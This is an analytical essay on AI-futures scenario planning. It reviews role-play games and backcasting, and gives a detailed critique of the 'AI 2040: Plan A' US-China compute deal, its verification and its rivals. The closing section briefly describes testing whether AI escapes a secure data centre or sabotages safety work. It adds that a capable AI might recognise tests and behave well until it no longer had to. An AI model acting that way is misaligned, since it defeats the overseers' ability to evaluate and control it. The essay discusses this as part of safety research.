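In a role-play, someone other than the scenario's author decides how China reacts to an American policy, and may do something the author would never have considered. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) surveys ways of thinking about the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and considers participatory methods such as role-play perhaps the most promising. These methods need to be realistic, draw on data and combine several fields. This conclusion led to *Intelligence Rising*, a game in which people play the leaders of governments and AI companies as the technology advances.

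The Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, used role-play at a workshop on AI strategy. In *Strategy Workshop Summary*, Cussins (2019) reports that players were frustrated because they felt they had too few tools, even in roles that seemed very powerful, and because poor coordination between sectors, or even within one group, made it harder to act decisively.

A government could use the first complaint by listing the powers its ministers would want in a crisis and checking whether the law provides them. But a game's designers decide which powers the players have. If a real president could block a company's training run but the rules don't allow it, the player's frustration comes from the game rather than from a gap in the law. Running the game again with different rules would help to distinguish the two.

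### Triggers and trip wires

In RAND's 2026 study of AGI forecasts, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts as material for scenarios and to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination are worth having whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if it comes soon, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense mainly if it comes late.

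They also dispute that early preparation has almost no downside. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones and hinder open-source developers and defensive uses of AI. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread out and nobody can count the inventions that were never made. In the regret example, they are part of the 30 that policy B loses if AI stagnates.

Different policies should also respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI can do in tests, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern even before anyone releases it. Support for workers can respond to visible effects such as job losses and falling wages. But the systems that deliver this support take years to legislate and set up, so governments have to start on them before the losses appear.

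Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, but they warn against letting these events set off a response automatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

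The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger obliges officials only to review the plan. But a government that ignored the earlier milestones could also hold a review and do nothing, and policy C is worth having only if the switch comes in time. A reasonable compromise would be to make cheap, reversible steps such as more frequent safety tests automatic, and leave expensive ones to a review with a deadline.

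### Evidence that scenarios improve decisions

None of the organisers of these AI exercises seems to have named a policy that a government changed as a result. The better evidence comes from a small number of experiments in other fields. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on managers' judgement, all with students. Scenarios made business students less confident in their forecasts in one experiment, but made psychology students more confident in another. In the third, scenarios made students less sensitive to the wording of a problem and more satisfied with their decisions. A separate field study found that companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but successful companies may be more likely to plan.

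Phadnis and colleagues studied experts who were advising American transport agencies on real investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Before a one-day workshop, the experts said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping a similar mix of professions in each group. In the morning, each group judged the investments within its own scenario. In the afternoon, the groups compared their conclusions across all the scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after each session.

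| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Judgements compared before and after | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 55% | 69% |
| Average confidence | No significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

A change in the table can mean different advice or a different level of confidence. At the state department, the share of judgements in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%, so the experts became somewhat more selective, but they remained about as confident as before. After working with several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making the investments, as advocates of scenario planning would hope.

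However, the agencies wanted advice from everyone, so there was no control group. A day of discussion with other experts might have changed people's minds even without scenarios. The 343 judgements also came from at most about 60 people, so they are weaker evidence than 343 independent judgements would be. It will take decades to find out whether the new advice was better than the old.

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) compared a decision tool based on scenarios with one based on forecasts. Participants used one of the two tools to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group chose strategies that worked across the full range of futures significantly more often. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

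Whether this was an improvement depends on what the worst cases are and how likely they are. In the regret example, someone who focuses on the worst case would choose policy B, which loses more on average at the stated probabilities. I think the experiment is good evidence that scenarios make people more cautious. But more caution is better decision-making only if people were not cautious enough before, and that needs a separate argument.

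The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* reviews research on environmental scenarios and finds that even well-made ones can fail to influence policy. They may contain irrelevant information, lack support from influential people or have no proper place in the organisation meant to use them. The Agency also notes that there is little research on the subject.

A government could produce better evidence quite cheaply by randomly assigning policy teams to receive either a set of AI scenarios or an equally long briefing without scenarios. Each team would write down its plan before and after reading its material. Assessors who did not know which teams had used the scenarios would then test all the plans against a future that none of the teams had seen.

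### When a false story persuades

In Phadnis and colleagues' morning sessions, experts who worked with only one scenario became more favourable to investments that were useful in it and less favourable to those that were not. The scenarios were assigned by chance, so receiving one gave an expert no evidence about which future was coming. Judging scenarios only by whether they change decisions is therefore a weak test, because a false but persuasive scenario could pass it.

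*Europe 2031* shows how this concern arises in AI policy. It tells a single story in which Europe fails to build its own AI industry, and ends with five recommendations. In *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, Frederike Kaltheuner summarises the plot as leaving Europe three options by 2031, which are to become an American protectorate, turn to China or fade into irrelevance. Kaltheuner finds the storytelling compelling and shares its sense of urgency, but objects, as the essay's title says, that the story is a bet and not a forecast. Weiler (2026), in a response also called *Europe 2031*, complains that the case for investing heavily in European data centres rests on assumptions that the story leaves implicit.

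Stories have an advantage over other kinds of argument because readers enjoy them. Avin points out that the qualities that make a story entertaining may not make it a good guide to the future, and that fiction writers face little accountability if they mislead people about AI. Policy scenarios have more serious purposes, but their writers also want people to finish reading them.

The simplest safeguard is to test the recommendation in somebody else's scenarios. Heavy public investment in data centres looks useful in Arms Race, where access to computing power is a strategic weapon, but less useful in Plateau, where capable models run on phones and laptops. The Centre for Future Generations recommends special zones with faster permits, which would attract private investment in data centres without large public spending, so taxpayers would lose less if AI progress stalled.

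Another safeguard is to list the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. RAND analysts developed a formal version of this method for the US Army after the Cold War. One such assumption in the data-centre argument, as Weiler summarises it, is that locating the data centres on European soil preserves Europe's autonomy. It might not if the chips and the best models still came from American companies.

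Organisers can also make criticism part of the exercise. In the transport workshops, every expert had to veto one to three investments as wasteful in the assigned scenario, so nobody could approve the whole list. It also helps to ask people to record their views before they read a story, because they can then see how much it changed their views and consider whether it gave them a good reason to change them.

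These safeguards work less well if the same few people wrote or reviewed all the scenarios. A ministry could reduce this problem by asking the policy's strongest opponents to write one.

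## Scenarios that recommend a path

An opponent's scenario can show a ministry how its policy might fail. To learn how a policy could succeed, planners often use backcasting, in which they start from the outcome they want and work back to the present.

Suppose a government wants inspectors in every large AI data centre by 2035. Countries would have to sign a treaty by about 2033, and engineers would need to have monitoring equipment working before anyone signed. Reasoning backwards from the goal, the government would conclude that it should work on the equipment this year. A forecaster who reasoned forwards from the present might never consider the treaty, because most paths don't lead to one.

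Each step of a recommended path has to be feasible and make the next one possible, and the whole path has to turn out better than the alternatives. Unlike a forecast, the path doesn't have to be likely. A doctor can be right to tell a patient to stop smoking even if most patients ignore the advice.

### A workshop with historians

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day trial of backcasting that RAND hosted in Washington in June 2024. The 12 participants included financiers, technologists and two former members of Congress. They split into two groups, and each group received a scenario for 2045 in which AI had made life much better. In *Rising Choir*, an AI tool lets billions of people take part directly in political decisions, and robots have helped make the world economy twenty times larger. In *The Singularis*,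 people with AI enhancements live peacefully beside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week. The participants imagined that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how their scenario came about, and a real journalist interviewed them about the book.

The Singularis group found a path in which patients ask for AI enhancements to treat chronic diseases, regulators approve them, and the treatments gradually go beyond curing an illness. This led the group to ask where treatment ends and enhancement begins, a question regulators could work on now.

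The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing its scenario, in which twentyfold growth between 2025 and 2045 means about 16% a year. Participants objected that new technology has not always raised productivity and that several large countries expect their populations to shrink.

Over lunch, the organisers presented historical cases on job losses from machinery, investment bubbles and monopolies. In the afternoon, both groups argued less about the scenarios and more about institutions and regulation. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped broaden the discussion. It may have, but the participants had already spent the morning on their objections and might have moved on without the history. The organisers did not formally evaluate its effect, and they suggest comparing workshops with and without it.

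They also recommend letting participants write their own scenarios, since this group had no shared idea of a good future with AI. People will always disagree about that, so backcasting may be most useful for finding early steps that many different good futures share.

### From 2026 to 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* has the purpose of a backcast, although its authors tell the story forwards, year by year. They follow an unusual rule, which Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A*. The American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when it pays. The main steps are these:

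1. In the late 2020s, repeated alarms like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model convince Washington that AI is moving too fast. AI dominates the 2028 election.
2. The new president proposes joint regulation to China, and China accepts.
3. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move almost all of them into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.
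4. Companies in several countries train more capable AI under a shared ceiling, and publish their research.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that outperforms top human experts, and set vast numbers of these AIs to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, once they are confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over dangers such as nuclear launches. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

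The governments enforce the deal through *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States builds its new data centres in places like Mongolia and China builds its own in places like Canada, so that each can destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Chips can also carry a kill switch that the rival controls.

This is a slowdown only compared with an uncontrolled race. By 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid work. Each citizen receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

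Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports a criticism from Richard Ngo, a researcher who helped to improve the plan. Ngo thinks readers cannot easily tell which parts are recommendations and which the authors added for realism. Larsen replied that a supplement sets this out. The claims also differ in the kind of support they have:

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can find about 98.5% of existing chips | Model |
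| A secret project with the rest would need over a decade | Model |
| World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s | Model |
| The deal could last a decade or two | Analogy with the START and Iran agreements |
| Fear of losing data centres deters cheating | Analogy with nuclear deterrence |
| An American president proposes the deal and governs wisely | Stipulated by the authors |
| China accepts | Authors' judgement of its interests |
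| Humans can control expert-level AI | Authors' judgement |
| Expert-level AI helps to solve alignment by about 2040 | Authors' judgement |

The models cover measurable quantities, such as chips and economic output. Whether the scenario ends well depends mostly on the last two rows, for which nobody has a trusted model.

The arms control analogy also has a limit. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. If it becomes possible to train dangerous AI on cheap hardware, genetic engineering is the closer comparison.

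### Would governments agree?

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

Alexander argues that China has reasons to accept the deal. It shares many of America's worries about AI, and it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Some of the critics Zvi quotes expect the talks to fail, with China refusing a deal that fixed its second place and America refusing one that gave up its lead. The scenario falls between these demands. America's share of the world's AI computing power drops from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

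Zvi replies that many agreements look impossible until a crisis, and that politics can change quickly, as it did with the Covid lockdowns. This is a fair answer to people who call the deal unthinkable, but a crisis might not push governments towards this particular plan. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that the US government might take over the AI companies instead, an option the reader could not find among the scenario's branches.

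Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan is incomplete as a deal because it describes in detail how governments would see each other's computing power and could destroy it, but barely explains how they would decide which uses to permit. If Chinese and American officials disagreed about whether a new model was safe, they would need a way to resolve the dispute without bombing each other's data centres.

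Other objections come from people who dislike the proposed controls or doubt the danger they are meant to address. The technologist Ramez Naam says the controls would violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. Zvi answers that free countries already accept many restrictions, and that the real disagreement is about whether superintelligence is coming. He says anyone who thinks it isn't should oppose the plan.

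Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, does not know which side is right. He suggests that both sides agree now on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make everyone more open to a pause. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that people would honour the agreement, because they have rushed past earlier red lines with almost no thought.

### Could either side cheat?

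Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide. Kokotajlo's team estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise names computing power as one of the most promising things to verify.

Alexander writes that America could be confident that at least 98.5% of *China's* chips were under inspection. But the team's own estimate, which a reader quotes under AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, is that a well-run Chinese effort could secretly acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the *world's* AI computing power. If China starts with 8% of the world total, 1.4% is more than a sixth of what it has. A president who had heard only the 98.5% figure would badly underestimate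 the risk.

One reader asked why a secret project would need over ten years for work that racing companies would finish in about one. The answer depends on the team's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, goes 6 times slower with a tenth of the computing power. At that rate, a project with about a nineteenth of the racing companies' computing power would need ten years to do one year of their work. Across the team's 80% range for the slowdown, 3.5 to 8 times, that fraction would be between a seventieth and a thirteenth. The team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects, and it lists such projects among the subjects that most need further work.

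Counting chips does not show whether the research done on them is safe, so the plan relies on *total research transparency* for that. Everyone else can see almost everything that a company's AI researchers can, such as training code and model designs, but model weights and customer data stay private.

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra of METR calls this the plan's "beating heart". She has direct experience of the alternative. When METR assessed the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to justify each question in advance, so it had little chance to find problems it had not already thought of. Company lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few METR employees could see all the information. A friend compared the process to auditing a building's security without blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of any unlocked doors.

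Cotra thinks full transparency would make rules much easier to write and almost trivial to enforce, but calls it "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and America would lose much of its lead over China. Cotra expects the world to settle for outside auditors with more limited access. I find this the most useful assessment of the plan, because Cotra identifies a weaker version that people are already trying and explains what they lose by settling for it.

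### Would the pause hold?

The scenario takes about ten years to get from the deal to superintelligence. Lifland estimates a roughly 35% to 40% risk, with wide error bars, that such a deal dissolves or loses much of its force within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the deal would have a 36% to 42% chance of lasting the decade. Kokotajlo's estimate of a 15% risk of catastrophe could then be right only if the world survived at least three-quarters of the breakdowns. Better AI might make the deal more stable over time, but the plan still has to work if the deal fails.

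Tom Davidson doubts that it does in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, comparing the plan to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with dry wood. The deal restrains software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, a race to superintelligence would go much faster than if nobody had paused.

The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last with the deal if it would take a year without it. Davidson uses a fivefold speed-up for each tenfold increase in computing power. The other rows use the team's best guess and the ends of its range, and assume that extra computing power speeds things up as much as a shortage slows them down.

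| Speed-up per tenfold increase | Breakdown in 2033 | Breakdown in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

The 2040 column extends the estimate to a 10,000-fold increase, and another limit, such as the time it takes to train a new model, would probably slow the explosion. But even the 2033 column leaves governments little time to react.

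The proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction. Davidson thinks the nuclear analogy undermines this proposal. In nuclear deterrence, neither side strikes because the other would strike back. By the same logic, China would not destroy America's data centres after catching it cheating, because America would then destroy China's. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or America could quickly rebuild. Both countries would lose most of their economies.

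Davidson suggests that AI systems could carry out the destruction without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy most of what both countries had built.

Davidson would rather start by freezing hardware and let software improve slowly, because governments could easily allow more chips later but would be very reluctant to destroy existing ones. The team replies that it prefers to limit software because algorithms, unlike chips, spread to secret projects. Neither side is sure, and the team now lists a version with limits on computing power among the scenarios it would like someone to write.

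### Stricter and looser plans

Some people who share the authors' fears favor Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", in which governments halt all frontier AI progress for at least a few years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work. He expects humans and AIs working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and proceed anyway. He allows that trying Plan A need not be fatal, because with enough competence and luck, the evidence it produced could persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

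The team's main objection to Plan S is that the agreement would not last. If a deal collapses after three years of Plan A, better AIs will already have done useful safety research, while three years of Plan S will have gained mostly time. So the choice depends on how long a deal would hold and whether near-human AI can be trusted with the research. But in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

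The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok asks what anyone could have learned about making Mythos safe if companies had paused in 2023. He argues that safety has improved alongside capability because customers want AI they can control. Larsen replies that Plan A scales quickly to expert-level AI and pauses there, rather than at today's level, because researchers could then study the dangerous kind of system or something close to it.

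A weaker plan can also deserve more effort if governments are more likely to adopt it. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 60% with no plan. If Plan A cuts it to 15% and has a 10% chance of adoption, it lowers the overall risk by 4.5 percentage points. A modest plan that cuts the risk only to 48% but has a 40% chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 4.8 points. Kokotajlo has moved somewhat in this direction, and now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

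Nobody can yet say whether Plan A beats its rivals, because nobody has worked them out in as much detail. The first item on the authors' list of further work is to write full scenarios for Plan S, for regulating domestically first, for limits on chip stocks and for a single international AI project. They argue that an outline may hide contradictions that show up when someone tells the plan step by step.

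They are unusually frank in the rest of the list. They want better evidence on how often comparable agreements fail, how the Chinese Communist Party would view the deal, and whether the deal should cover AI weapons. They call their economic model "relatively scrappy". They also want a workable rule for AI persuasion that distinguishes helping people learn from convincing them that you are right.

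### A treaty instead of a story

One reviewer, in *Plan A by AI 2040*, places the scenario "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI wrote a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with commentary on each part and precedents from existing agreements.

A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would be over the limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The halt could last for decades.

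The draft also bans research aimed at superintelligence, whereas Plan A would publish it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for ten years, a model trained at the legal limit would match one trained with about 6 × 10²⁸ operations today. The limit would then prevent very little, so the treaty also depends on slowing research.

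Legal text exposes different weaknesses than a story does. A lawyer can ask whether 16 chips is the right number or who counts as a researcher, and a negotiator can strike out a clause. Readers of a story can more easily see how one side might react to the other. But Scher and colleagues start from leaders who already want a halt, and they admit that the political will does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures and working up to the full agreement. *Plan A* at least has to explain how a president comes to propose the deal, although it has to assume that the president is wise.

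The two proposals disagree about what an American pause alone would achieve. Scher and colleagues think it would give about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo thinks China's progress depends so much on America's that slowing America's would slow China's too. The proposals broadly agree on a deal with China, but this is not independent confirmation, since Kokotajlo and Larsen both commented on the draft treaty.

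### What people could test before adopting the plan

Verification is the easiest part to test. A government could fill a data centre with chips, let a hostile team try to hide a forbidden training run, and count how often inspectors catch it and how often they raise false alarms. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* offers a design that experts could attack first on paper and later in the laboratory. Inspectors could also try to trace every AI chip in one cooperating country and see how many they miss. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argues that such research would lower the cost of a future agreement, though he expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons. Today's trials cannot show how well the equipment would hold up against a cheater with millions of expert-level AIs looking for a flaw.

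Companies could test the estimate behind several of the plan's figures by giving some research teams much less computing power than others and comparing their progress. The result would apply to a modest reduction in computing power for human researchers with AI assistants, so applying it to fully automated research would still require a large extrapolation.

Lawyers could review the plan now and say whether a president may force companies to publish their research, and whether Congress would have to approve a foreign kill switch on American chips. If either step needs a new law, the authors would have to add that law to the path and allow time for it.

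Negotiation exercises can reveal sticking points. Rich Girven describes a crisis game about the race to AGI in which the need for credible technical verification came up repeatedly over six runs. Organizers of a game built around *Plan A* could offer players who know Chinese politics 20% of the world's computing power and see what they demand in return. Their answers would help improve the offer but would not commit Beijing to anything.

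Researchers can also test whether today's AI escapes from a secure data centre or sabotages safety work. They cannot be sure the results will apply to AI as capable as top experts, because such an AI might recognise the test and behave well until it no longer had to. Kokotajlo cites such hidden failures as a main reason alignment needs years rather than months.

No one can find out in advance whether a president would destroy most of the economy to punish cheating. The threat works only if the other side believes it, so even a president who would never carry it out has a reason to say they would.
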